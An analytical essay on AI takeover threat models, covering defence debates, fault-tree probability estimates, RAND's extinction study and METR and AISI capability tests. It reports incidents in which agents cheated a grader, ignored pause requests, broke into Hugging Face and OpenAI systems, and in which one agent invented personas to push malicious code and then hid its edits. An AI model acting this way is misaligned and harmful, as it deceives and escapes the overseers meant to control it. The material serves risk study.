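He is more optimistic than most security experts about software. An attacker with the only superhuman bug-finder would do great damage at first, but once developers had similar tools, they could find the bugs before releasing their programs. Part of his evidence is a falling rate of bugs per thousand lines of code, but this is weak evidence because he took it from a survey by an AI research tool. The Windows on Theory essay also predicts that defenders will eventually benefit more from AI, even if attackers adopt the tools sooner, because AI makes it cheaper to fix bugs and could give a small hospital round-the-clock security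 staff. It makes this prediction less confidently for biological weapons.

Vitalik Buterin says these defences can work only if the leading AI does not control all the local forces that provide physical security, cannot hack everyone's defences at once, and does not control information so completely that nobody wants to prepare. To help prevent that control of information, he suggests giving people their own AI to analyse what a more persuasive AI tells them. Their AI could be slightly weaker, since the person would be thinking too.

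Yudkowsky, who hadn't yet read the essay, doubted that people build defences just because they can. He asked where he could find an AI that talks people out of delusions that other AIs have encouraged, and why nobody had built one beforehand. One missing product doesn't prove much, but it is a fair example of the gap between inventing a defence and having it ready in time.

### When the strongest systems fail together

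Buterin's proposals depend on people having at least one capable AI on their side. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, points out that in the ending Buterin criticises, nobody works out how to make an AI loyal. The AIs planning the attack would also be designing the defences. Abram Demski, another commenter, adds that these AIs could fail to produce any defence that would stop them, or produce a poor one.

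Tom Davidson replied that withholding defences would be risky for the AI. Its developer could ask it for the 50 most promising defences and ask human experts for another 50. If the experts found an excellent idea that the AI had missed, the developer would have reason to suspect it. Kokotajlo thinks the AI could run many impressive safety projects while neglecting the few that mattered, and people would disagree about whether the neglect proved anything. Davidson's check would probably catch a clumsy omission, but it would work less well for defences that no human expert had thought of, which become more likely as the AI gets further ahead.

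They also disagreed about how long a lag would be too long for trustworthy AIs. Kokotajlo fears six months would be too long during very rapid progress. Davidson thinks it might be fine, because installing defences and carrying out a takeover would both take years. Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expects making an AI trustworthy would delay a careful company by more than that.

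In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, a review of Carlsmith's report, Aschenbrenner (2021) argues that powerful agents usually keep one another in check. His example is China, which he considers badly misaligned with human interests. It has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military, yet it hasn't taken over the world. He finds it implausible that many different AI systems would all fail in the same way, and expects that American and Chinese military AIs, for example, would fight each other if told to.

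Carlsmith answers in the review that the systems could all fail for the same reason. If nobody knows how to build powerful AIs that don't seek power, everyone who builds powerful AIs will build ones that do. There may also be few separate designs. Kokotajlo told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that if one to five companies each run a million copies of their best one to three AIs, about ten "minds" will decide almost everything.

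If each of ten such minds has a 30% chance of being hostile, and the chances are independent, the chance that all ten are hostile is about six in a million (0.3¹⁰). If all ten depend on whether researchers have solved one shared problem, that chance could be 30%. The actual figure is probably somewhere in between, since companies borrow one another's methods but don't train identical models. So the protection that rivals provide depends much more on how different they are than on how many there are.

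Ten hostile AIs might not be allies. A commenter on Buterin's essay suggested that one could offer to help people against the other nine in exchange for a share of the future. Another commenter replied that people couldn't enforce the deal once the AI no longer needed them. Carlsmith expects complicated bargaining between people and AIs that aren't yet overwhelmingly powerful, and takes some comfort from it. But he also describes a world where very powerful AIs each want clicks for a different website. None of them wins, but people can no longer compete with any of them.

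People could stay competitive by learning to build AIs that are both powerful and trustworthy, or by relying on other advantages, such as weaker AI tools, existing armies and control over chips. Aschenbrenner has a lot of faith in control over chips, because a navy can stop shipments and missiles can destroy data centres. Carlsmith replies that running a trained AI takes much less computing power than training one, that the AI might hide, and that the people with the missiles might not believe the threat was real. He thinks such advantages would be a temporary fix at best if AI kept improving.

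### One agent in two worlds

Suppose an AI agent is as good as the best human hackers, traders and persuaders, but can't invent new physical technology. It has escaped from its developer and runs 10,000 copies of itself on stolen servers. In one world, AI does a little office work, and people still drive the lorries, run the power stations and approve large payments. In another, AI systems manage most companies, robots do most physical work, and people are using 300 million other AI copies as skilled as the agent. The result in the second world depends heavily on whose side those 300 million copies take.

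| | Little automation | Much automation, other AIs loyal to people | Much automation, other AIs side with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other AI copies | Few | 300 million opponents | 300 million allies |
| What a network connection can reach | Money, data and people's inboxes | Factories, vehicles and weapons too, but well guarded | Factories, vehicles and weapons that its allies already run |
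| Who does the physical work | People it must hire or deceive | Robots it must hijack | Robots its allies control |
| Cost to people of shutting AI down | Small | Very large | Very large |

In the first world, the agent could hide and grow fairly easily, like the single escaped AI that worries Karnofsky, because few other AIs would be looking for it. But it would still need millions of people to keep its computers running, and people could switch AI off without losing much. It might do terrible harm, but it would need far greater abilities, very successful diplomacy, or years of automation by somebody else in order to rule.

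The second world has much more for the agent to seize, but if the other AIs are loyal, they outnumber its copies 30,000 to one. The agent could still do damage, because it can choose its target from everything the defenders have to protect. If 1,000 separate systems controlled vital equipment and the agent had a 1% chance of breaking into each, it would get into about ten on average. That might black out several cities, but the other 990 or so systems would still be working for people.

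If the 300 million copies take the agent's side, an agent half as clever would have nearly the same chance of taking over, and the takeover might not need an escaped agent at all. An agent in the first world could wait for people to build the second, but it would risk the new AIs not taking its side.

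## Listing what a takeover requires

Researchers and expert panels have published several lists of what an AI would need to escape human control. The lists share many items, but they were written to answer different questions, and few separate what an AI must have from what would merely help it. To judge a takeover scenario, a reader needs to know both what the items are and how they relate to each other.

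### What the published lists contain

In section 6.3.1 of his report on power-seeking, Carlsmith surveys ways AI systems could gain power, such as breaking into computers, influencing people and developing new technology. An AI wouldn't have to use them all. For instance, one that could pay for its own servers would have less need to hack anyone else's.

Carlsmith later drew up a framework for when an AI would rationally choose to attempt a takeover. The AI must be able to make plans, act on them and stick to them, and it must consider takeover among its options. It must also care about effects in the world over a long enough period. An AI that only cares about delivering a coffee in the next five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that needs a year. Finally, it must judge the attempt better than behaving well, which depends on what it would gain, how bad failure would be and how likely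 it is to succeed. The mechanisms in his earlier report mostly affect the chance of success.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by a large group of experts, concentrates on capabilities. Its table includes persuasion, theory of mind (inferring what people believe and want), situational awareness (the AI's knowledge of itself and its circumstances), and autonomous replication and adaptation (making and maintaining copies of itself and changing its methods). But the report says that experts "do not know exactly what combinations of capabilities (if any)" would let an AI undermine human control, and that the answer would depend on where people use the AI and what safeguards they have.

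A year later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still reports no agreement among experts on which capabilities an AI would need, or at what levels. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the report judged that the systems of the time couldn't cause humanity to lose control. AI would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown to do that.

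Stix and colleagues compared the International AI Safety Report with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Both documents mention deception, replication, situational awareness and AI research. The code also includes power-seeking and resistance to having one's goals changed, which are propensities rather than capabilities. They also report that researchers disagree about what each capability consists of, and that some doubt an AI would need to copy itself.

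The necessary levels are even less clear. Anthropic has set a threshold for AI research at the point where an AI could do all the work of one of its entry-level remote researchers. Google DeepMind has set one at the point where AI has substantially sped up AI development. Neither threshold shows how much AI research ability a takeover would require. Stix and colleagues add that there is no agreed way to judge a combination of abilities, such as moderate hacking skill and excellent persuasion. This is partly why they focus on affordances and permissions instead.

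| List | What it covers | Examples | Which items are necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's mechanisms | Ways to gain power | Hacking, influence over people, new technology | An AI could use some without the others |
| Carlsmith's later framework | Conditions for a rational attempt | Planning, long-term aims, good enough odds | All three groups, if the attempt is deliberate |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* and the 2025 edition | Capabilities that could undermine control | Persuasion, situational awareness, replication | Experts disagree |
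| Stix and colleagues | Mainly the AI's surroundings | Use, affordances, permissions | No consensus on capabilities |

Two more recent lists disagree about autonomy. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) treats it as a necessary condition for loss of control. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) also list autonomy, along with capability, access, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards. But they say the list is not a universal checklist, because people can do severe harm with an AI that has little autonomy. The disagreement mostly disappears once the outcome is specified. A terrorist might use an obedient AI to kill millions of people, which would be a catastrophe but not an AI takeover.

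### How the requirements change with the route

Even for takeover alone, no single list of required capabilities fits every scenario. Researchers who compared seven published scenarios found that they differ greatly in what the AI must be able to do.

| Scenario | Where the AIs start | What they must be able to do | What people must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | One system with almost no resources | Defeat everyone from that position | Build it, then release it or fail to contain it |
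| Flash economy | Many AI-run organisations that spread within months | Build their own infrastructure, then take over | Share the key breakthroughs and fail to regulate in time |
| What failure looks like, part 1 | Running more and more of the economy | Nothing beyond their ordinary work | Keep delegating while little goes visibly wrong |
| What failure looks like, part 2 | In wide use, with some already causing harm | Strike together during a crisis | Keep deploying AI despite a series of disasters |
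| Another (outer) alignment failure story | In control of factories, drones and money | Seize the sensors and controls people use to supervise them | Patch each small failure and carry on |
| Production web | AI-run companies that trade with one another | Defeat late resistance from a strong position | Keep deploying AI despite obvious danger signs |
| Soft takeoff leads to decisive strategic advantage | One well-funded project far ahead of its rivals | Defeat both people and rival AIs | Let one project build up a large lead |

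The fast scenarios assume a very capable AI. In "brain in a box", people would oppose the system almost as soon as it acted, so it would need to gain control of resources that other people own, probably by hacking and persuasion. AIs that already run factories might only need to be good at using robots and drones. The slow scenarios assume less about the AI's abilities but more human error, since people would have to keep giving the AIs power for years, often after clear warnings.

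A critic therefore needs different evidence against each scenario. Showing that no AI could escape and win from nothing would count heavily against "brain in a box" but hardly at all against the first version of "what failure looks like", in which nobody fights. Evidence that governments act firmly after small disasters would count heavily against the second version, in which people keep deploying AI through a series of disasters. It would hardly affect "brain in a box", which leaves no time for a response. The historical evidence about such restraint is mixed. Governments have fought wars without using nuclear weapons that might have helped them, which suggests that people can hold back from an obviously dangerous technology. However, people kept burning fossil fuels long after scientists had plausible evidence of climate change, because the benefits were large and immediate.

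The ability a takeover requires can also change during a scenario. In the second version of "What failure looks like", the AIs wait until society is already in trouble, such as during a war or a natural disaster, when AIs too weak to take over in an ordinary year might succeed.

### Drawing the requirements as a tree

A tree diagram can show alternatives that a plain list hides. The outcome goes at the top, and the things that would bring it about go below it. An AND joint means that everything directly below it must happen, and an OR joint means that one of those things is enough. The analyst keeps splitting items until each is small enough to judge separately. Engineers use similar diagrams, called fault trees, to study how a reactor or an aircraft might fail.

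The numbers in this example are invented, and each is the chance that an AI could manage that item. The example also assumes that the items are independent, though in reality success at one often makes success at another more likely.

- Takeover (AND)
  - Resources: 0.8
  - Labour (OR)
    - Persuading people: 0.5
    - Using robots: 0.2
  - Getting past opponents (OR)
    - Concealment: 0.3
    - Superior force: 0.1

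The calculation starts at the bottom, where the AI fails to get labour only if both persuasion and robots fail. The probability of that is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the probability that it gets labour is 0.6. The probability that it fails to get past its opponents is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, so the probability that it succeeds is 0.37. Multiplying the probabilities at the AND joint gives 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.37, or about 0.18.

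Suppose a writer publishes only one story, in which the AI gets resources, persuades people to work for it and stays hidden. That story has a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.12. A reader who treated this as the chance of takeover would miss about a third of the total, which comes from cases where this story fails and another works.

The tree also shows the minimal sufficient sets, which are groups of capabilities and affordances that are together enough for takeover, but not if any one of them is removed. Choosing one item below each OR joint gives four such sets.

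| Minimal sufficient set | Probability that the AI has everything in it |
|---|---|
| Resources, persuasion, concealment | 0.12 |
| Resources, robots, concealment | 0.048 |
| Resources, persuasion, superior force | 0.04 |
| Resources, robots, superior force | 0.016 |

These add up to 0.224, which is more than the tree's 0.18. The sum is too high because the sets overlap. An AI that had resources and concealment and could use both people and robots would have two complete sets, so the sum counts that case twice.

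Resources appear in all four sets, so an AI without them can't succeed in this example. Every other item has a substitute. If better monitoring made concealment impossible, the total would fall to 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.1, or about 0.05, and the AI would have to rely on force. If companies built so many robots that the AI could certainly use them, the total would rise to 0.8 × 0.37, or about 0.30, and persuasion would no longer matter. Unlike a plain list, the sets show which safeguards would help most and which the AI could get around.

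### Four ways a tree can go wrong

The arithmetic is easy, but it only helps if the tree describes the problem well, which depends partly on whether it includes all the routes to takeover. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that trying to anticipate how a superintelligence would defeat people is futile, for the same reason that nobody can predict a superhuman chess program's exact moves. It still sketches the steps such an AI might take and the abilities behind them, including deception, persuasion, programming, hacking and AI research. An analyst can similarly divide the tree by what the AI must achieve, then add a branch for methods nobody has thought of.

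Leaving out a branch causes a much larger error if the branch is a separate route to takeover than if it is another way to meet one requirement. If the AI has a 0.1 chance of finding some unknown source of labour, the chance of getting labour rises from 0.6 to 0.64, and the total rises only from 0.18 to 0.19. But if people hand over control, the AI needs nothing else in the tree. That route joins the others through an OR joint at the top, so a 0.1 chance of it raises the total from 0.18 to 1 − 0.82 × 0.9, or about 0.26.

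A useful way to find forgotten routes is to change one assumption at a time, as the researchers who compared the seven scenarios did. When they lowered the ability required, they got a scenario in which an AI only slightly better than its rivals finds one good trick, perhaps a method of manipulation that works on almost everyone. This AI doesn't need to be brilliant at research, but the scenario is possible only if society has a weakness that serious.

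Anyone listing requirements should also check that each one is necessary, by removing it, leaving everything else in place and seeing whether the AI could still succeed. Replication is unnecessary on some routes. An escaped AI with one stolen server would probably need to copy itself, but Magma, the company in Cotra's story, makes hundreds of thousands of copies of its AI for its own reasons. A tree should therefore place "the AI copies itself" and "its developer copies it" below an OR joint. Superintelligence may also be unnecessary. Some of the definitions of loss of control that Stix and colleagues collected refer to it, but the computer scientist Stuart Russell's requires only a "sufficiently capable machine".

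Researchers also have to be able to observe each item, or at least evidence about it. They can get indirect evidence of an AI's "strategic competence", for example, by testing whether it keeps a small business going for a month without help. Affordances are usually easier to check than abilities. A company can find out, for instance, which of its AIs have access to a bank account. Concealment is especially hard to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models increasingly recognise some tests as tests and behave differently in them. It also warns that failing to find a risk doesn't show that the risk is low. A low estimate for concealment is therefore less trustworthy than a low estimate for robots, which people can count.

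The remaining mistake is counting the same thing twice. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, an AI needs knowledge of itself and its surroundings to replicate, so replication is linked to situational awareness. Deception is also linked to it, since an AI that behaves well only under test has to recognise the test. An analyst might give situational awareness a probability of 0.6 and replication 0.5, then multiply them to get 0.3. But if the 0.5 already allowed for the chance that the AI lacks situational awareness, the correct answer is 0.5. This mistake understates the risk, unlike adding up overlapping sets, which overstates it.

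Sienicki and Sienicki apply similar discipline without using probabilities. For a sudden catastrophe, they trace a path from some hazardous use or behaviour of AI to real damage, then to wide spread, failed intervention, a disaster for civilisation and failed recovery. In their path to gradual disempowerment, people transfer authority to AI, lose their real influence and finally lose any realistic way to get it back. The authors insist that each step needs its own evidence. For example, proof that an AI can shut down a power grid doesn't show that engineers couldn't restart it.

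Their last step, failed recovery, is missing from the worked example. A takeover has to be something people cannot reverse, so a fuller tree would need another branch below the top AND joint for keeping control. If the AI had a 0.5 chance of keeping control, the total would fall from 0.18 to 0.09.

### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which tries to work out what AI would need to cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project and carried it out with an engineer and a mathematician, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, so a single convincing scenario would disprove it. They thought people were too adaptable, numerous and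 widely scattered for AI to wipe out.

Vermeer's team examined whether an AI could kill every human through nuclear war, pathogens or deliberate warming of the climate. They did not assess whether an AI would try, and they counted an attempt as successful only if it left no survivors.

They concluded that nuclear weapons probably couldn't kill everyone. Even an AI that launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads would leave survivors, since there aren't enough to hit everybody or contaminate all usable farmland. The fires would also put less ash into the air than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs did.

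The team considered pathogens a plausible threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. He says a combination of pathogens could probably kill almost everyone it reached. The AI's main difficulty would be reaching communities that isolated themselves as soon as they heard about the pandemic. The team couldn't determine whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk, but they couldn't rule it out.

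Ordinary climate change wouldn't be enough either, according to Vermeer, because people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does and last for hundreds or thousands of years. An AI that secretly arranged to make enough of them could leave people nowhere to live. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report, which calls this "a true extinction threat" and says it might refute the team's hypothesis. The report adds that it is unclear how AI would help bring it about.

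So the findings don't clearly settle whether the hypothesis is true. The team found a method that could kill everyone, but not a convincing account of how an AI would carry it out. A tree would put whether the method could work and whether an AI could carry it out on separate branches. Vermeer judges that extinction by AI would be very hard but not completely impossible, which is a reasonable reading of the findings for the three methods the team studied.

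The team also identified four things that the AI would need:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep operating without people

Vermeer says that an AI lacking any one of these four would fail. He also thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI that had them all, perhaps without meaning to.

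The first item is doubtful as a general requirement. The team included it because they found that none of their three scenarios could happen by accident. But in "production web", people die out because AI-run companies use up resources that people need, even though no company aims at extinction. An AI only needs an aim that leads it to take what people live on, just as a builder can destroy an ants' nest without wanting to harm the ants. The team didn't study that route, so their finding isn't evidence against it.

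Their fourth item, by contrast, is well justified. A disease that spread everywhere would soon leave nobody to run the power stations, while the AI would still have to find the people who had isolated themselves. The team accepts that human helpers could do the AI's physical work instead of robots, but the helpers would be dying too. On the labour branch of this tree, people could therefore do the early work, but only machines would be left to do the rest.

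### The reply to RAND, and control without extinction

The month after RAND's report came out, the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation concerned with threats to humanity's survival, published a reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. The Observatory objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. It argues that by choosing them, RAND was in effect trying to predict what something much cleverer than its own researchers would do.

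This objection is fair, because studying three methods can't support a general conclusion that extinction is very hard without some reason to think that the other methods are no easier. However, the reply doesn't name another physical method of killing everyone. One reader asked for one, pointing out that even a very intelligent AI would have a limited set of tools. RAND's basic point, that people are numerous and scattered, would also apply to many methods that the team didn't consider.

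The reply's stronger argument is that an AI wouldn't have to kill everyone to take over. People who seize power seldom kill all of their subjects. The Netherlands, with 9 million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or roughly one in every 8,000 inhabitants. An AI in control could cause extinction later, by any means and at any speed, if that was its goal.

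The Dutch example shows that a conqueror may have to kill relatively few people, but Germany had also invaded with a large army and could credibly threaten to bomb more cities. An AI would need some equally credible threat. Other countries defeated Germany within five years and the Dutch regained control, so the occupation wouldn't count as a takeover by the definition used here. A worldwide takeover would leave no outside country to reverse it, but the AI would first have to overcome all of those countries.

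The reply adds that an AI might avoid much of the fighting by manipulating the media until people didn't want to resist, or by stealing money and hiring whoever it needed. It calls all this speculative and says that calculation could do little to prove or disprove it. Its title therefore sounds more confident than its argument, though it does identify a route to takeover that RAND left out.

Another reader complained that the reply "moves the goalpost", since RAND had deliberately limited its study to ways of killing everyone. The reader is right about the study's scope, but an AI could take control first and cause extinction afterwards, so even a tree that covers only extinction needs a branch for takeover. On that branch, once the AI has won, it no longer has to hide and nobody has the power to stop it. The Observatory answered that a ruler can order some of its subjects to kill others,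 as has happened in many genocides.

Takeover and extinction therefore need different trees. The table shows what happens to RAND's four requirements when the outcome is takeover.

| RAND's requirement for extinction | Does takeover need it? |
|---|---|
| The objective of causing extinction | No. Many other aims would do, and control could even pass to AIs gradually without a plan |
| Control over key physical systems | Yes in some form, though people may have handed it over |
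| Persuading people and avoiding detection | On secret routes, yes. Less so if the AI has superior force or people keep delegating |
| Operating without people | No, as long as enough people keep working |

A takeover could go ahead without at least two of the four requirements on RAND's list, so RAND's results are much less informative about takeover than about extinction. But a takeover would also require something that isn't on the list, because the AI would have to stay in control of living people, who may keep resisting.

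The reply also notes that RAND's full report expresses more concern than Vermeer's article suggests. The report takes seriously the possibility that an AI could deceive the people who control nuclear weapons or get into the weapons systems itself. It doesn't count these as extinction threats because some people would survive the resulting war. But a war on that scale could leave the survivors too weak to resist an AI that had protected its computers and still had power and machines.

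RAND's researchers recognise that an attacker might combine methods. As The Sociable reports, they say a pathogen might not have to stay more than 99% lethal if the AI also attacked the surviving population centres with nuclear weapons. They also warn that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. A tree that gives each method its own branch below one OR joint would miss any minimal sufficient set made up of methods that are each insufficient alone.

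A combination of attacks can leave more survivors than multiplying their death rates suggests, because the people who escape one attack are often well placed to escape the next. A remote island that a disease never reaches, for example, is also an unlikely target for a missile. If three attacks each killed 99% of whoever was left, the world's 8 billion people would fall to 80 million, then 800,000, then 8,000, which is close to the few thousand that Vermeer thinks could revive the species. But if all three attacks missed the same 100,000 islanders, at least those people would survive, however deadly the attacks were elsewhere. To cause extinction, the AI would have to go after those islanders in particular, though it could probably leave them alone if it only wanted control.

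## What tests and incidents show

Some of the requirements on such a tree involve only a computer, so researchers can test them now. These include working for long periods without help, breaking into networks, copying software to new machines and cooperating with other agents. In two unplanned incidents in July 2026, AI agents combined several of these abilities against real organisations.

### How long a task an AI can finish

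*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the 50% time horizon. This rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take human experts. METR timed experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the tasks to AI models. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, though it usually works several times faster than the expert. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

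METR runs each task six times and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes an expert time *t* and the model's 50% horizon is *h*, the predicted chance of success is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*), where *k* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If the horizon is two hours and *k* is 1, the model would succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks but would reach 99% only on tasks of about a minute. A plan that allows one attempt needs steps that work nearly every time, so a model with a long 50% horizon can still be likely to fail at it.

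The time horizon has become harder to measure as models have improved. METR has warned since May 2026 on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its set of tasks. Estimates below that limit look fairly stable. When METR (2026) enlarged the set in January and re-estimated 14 models, the new figures generally fell within the old margins of error.

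Multiplying the time horizon by the same amount doesn't always represent the same progress, however. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

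*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, published on 20 November 2026. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse at work that requires judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. Planning a takeover is more like designing such tests than like debugging, because no program can check the plan in advance.

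Ordinary jobs also differ from METR's tasks, which are self-contained and come with clear rules for success. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real work. He says OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. He had little comparable data from Anthropic.

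METR itself studied Anthropic from the inside that autumn. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that the company's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though it was very unsure of that share. Staff told METR they used AI mostly as an assistant. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR found most useful, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. Both claims could be right, since AI can speed up a laboratory's well-defined work while still struggling with messier projects.

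### Attacking networks and making copies

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested whether AI can carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated computer network. An AI completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs, and a later test produced 6 successes in 10. If the steps were independent and equally hard, the success rate per step would be about 96.3% in the first test and 98.4% in the second. A small gain in reliability at each step can therefore double the success rate of a long attack.

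Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a system's success rate. A system with a constant 45% success rate would succeed three times or fewer in about a quarter of ten-run tests, and six times or more in another quarter. The results show that AI can sometimes complete all 32 steps in sequence, but on their own they are weak evidence of how fast it is improving.

AISI also tests separate parts of self-replication, and success rates on these tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. AISI cautions that this doesn't mean a model could replicate under real conditions, where it would have to complete all the parts in order while people tried to stop it. If replication needed four independent parts and the AI managed each 60% of the time, it would complete all four about 13% of the time.

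### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a difficult hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data by exploiting a particular flaw in a program. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI intended to keep the agents offline and separate from one another, but they could all access the same internal store of software. Agents stuck on impossible tasks began using the store to leave each other messages.

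Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who work for METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents then sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

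The agents had already worked out the hidden answers by cheating. They mistakenly expected the grader to check how they had found the answers, and hoped Hugging Face's private data would show them how to fool it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the company's grader did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

The intrusion still got far. The agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one and obtained some private data. They also organised themselves. One agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run an experiment for the group. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably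 couldn't have reached, even given a very long time.

OpenAI reports that agents blocked one another's work and ignored requests to pause, and that some refused to take part because they judged the attack unethical. But refusal was rare. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in.

The agents depended on much that people had provided, usually by accident. OpenAI supplied the computers, the shared software store and enough running time for some agents to work for days. The agents got into Hugging Face with login details that its users had left exposed on the internet, and launched much of the attack from another company's customer workspace, which they had also broken into. OpenAI had not applied the safeguards it uses for its public products. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would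 have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but no such monitor was running during this test.

People also missed warnings. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know how significant that behavior was. Rebuilding the software store erased the messages, but agents started a new board on 8 July, soon after testing resumed. Sable's opponents also miss the signs, and these events make that part of the story look less contrived.

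The attack slowed early on 12 July, when many agents stopped at the same moment. By then, all eleven agents that the investigators ranked as the main coordinators had stopped. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended the runs, but don't know which. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July. Some noted that their logins had failed and waited for access to return.

Agents then went further into OpenAI's own systems and gained administrator control of a research cluster. Hugging Face could lock the agents out, but only OpenAI could switch them off. OpenAI detected them on 19 July, eleven days after the first message on the new board, and began stopping the test runs.

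The account has some weak points. Wijk and colleagues used AI agents for much of the work of reading over a thousand very long records, and the agents made mistakes. The researchers warn that the agents may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the attack was. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the researchers state that the company removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the text marks a cut.

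### A maintainer who said no

The second incident was smaller but involved more direct contact with people. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve challenges on simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

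Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, so they aren't 19 separate examples of the same ability.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source program that the public uses. It invented several people and used them to press a volunteer maintainer to accept the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, but the maintainer still refused. Elsewhere, a member of the public became suspicious of some code and opened it in a secure environment. Later agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left behind.

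These agents needed the internet access that AISI had given them. They also needed strangers to trust them, and the strangers mostly didn't. On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems and ended every run within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm in the real world, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because people were careful.

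AISI can't tell exactly when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led it to believe that the challenge had no solution within the rules. Both problems make its motives hard to interpret, but they matter less for judging its ability, because the maintainer was real whether or not the agent knew it.

One refusal doesn't show how often such an attempt would succeed. An agent could approach many maintainers until one accepted the code, but anyone who refused might warn the others, as with recruiting helpers.

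### From the parts to the whole

Suppose a plan has 20 independent steps and an AI succeeds at each 95% of the time. It will complete the plan only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰) if it can't recover from errors. But a capable agent could notice that a step had failed and try again. If it noticed 80% of its failures and retried those steps once, with the same 95% chance of success, its success rate per step would rise to 98.8%, and it would complete the plan 79% of the time.

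Some failures can't be repaired because they alert people who can end the attempt. Suppose the agent notices every failure and can try again, but each failure has a chance *e* of exposing it. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, the agent's chance of completing a step before being exposed is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*e*). The table uses a *p* of 0.95.

| Chance that a failure exposes the agent | Chance of completing 20 steps |
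|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 5% | 95% |
| 20% | 81% |
| 50% | 59% |
| 100% | 36% |

The same skill can therefore produce very different results depending on how closely people are watching. A test on a simulated network shows whether an agent can link the steps of an attack, but it is little evidence of which row of the table applies outside the test unless the simulated defenders react as real ones would.

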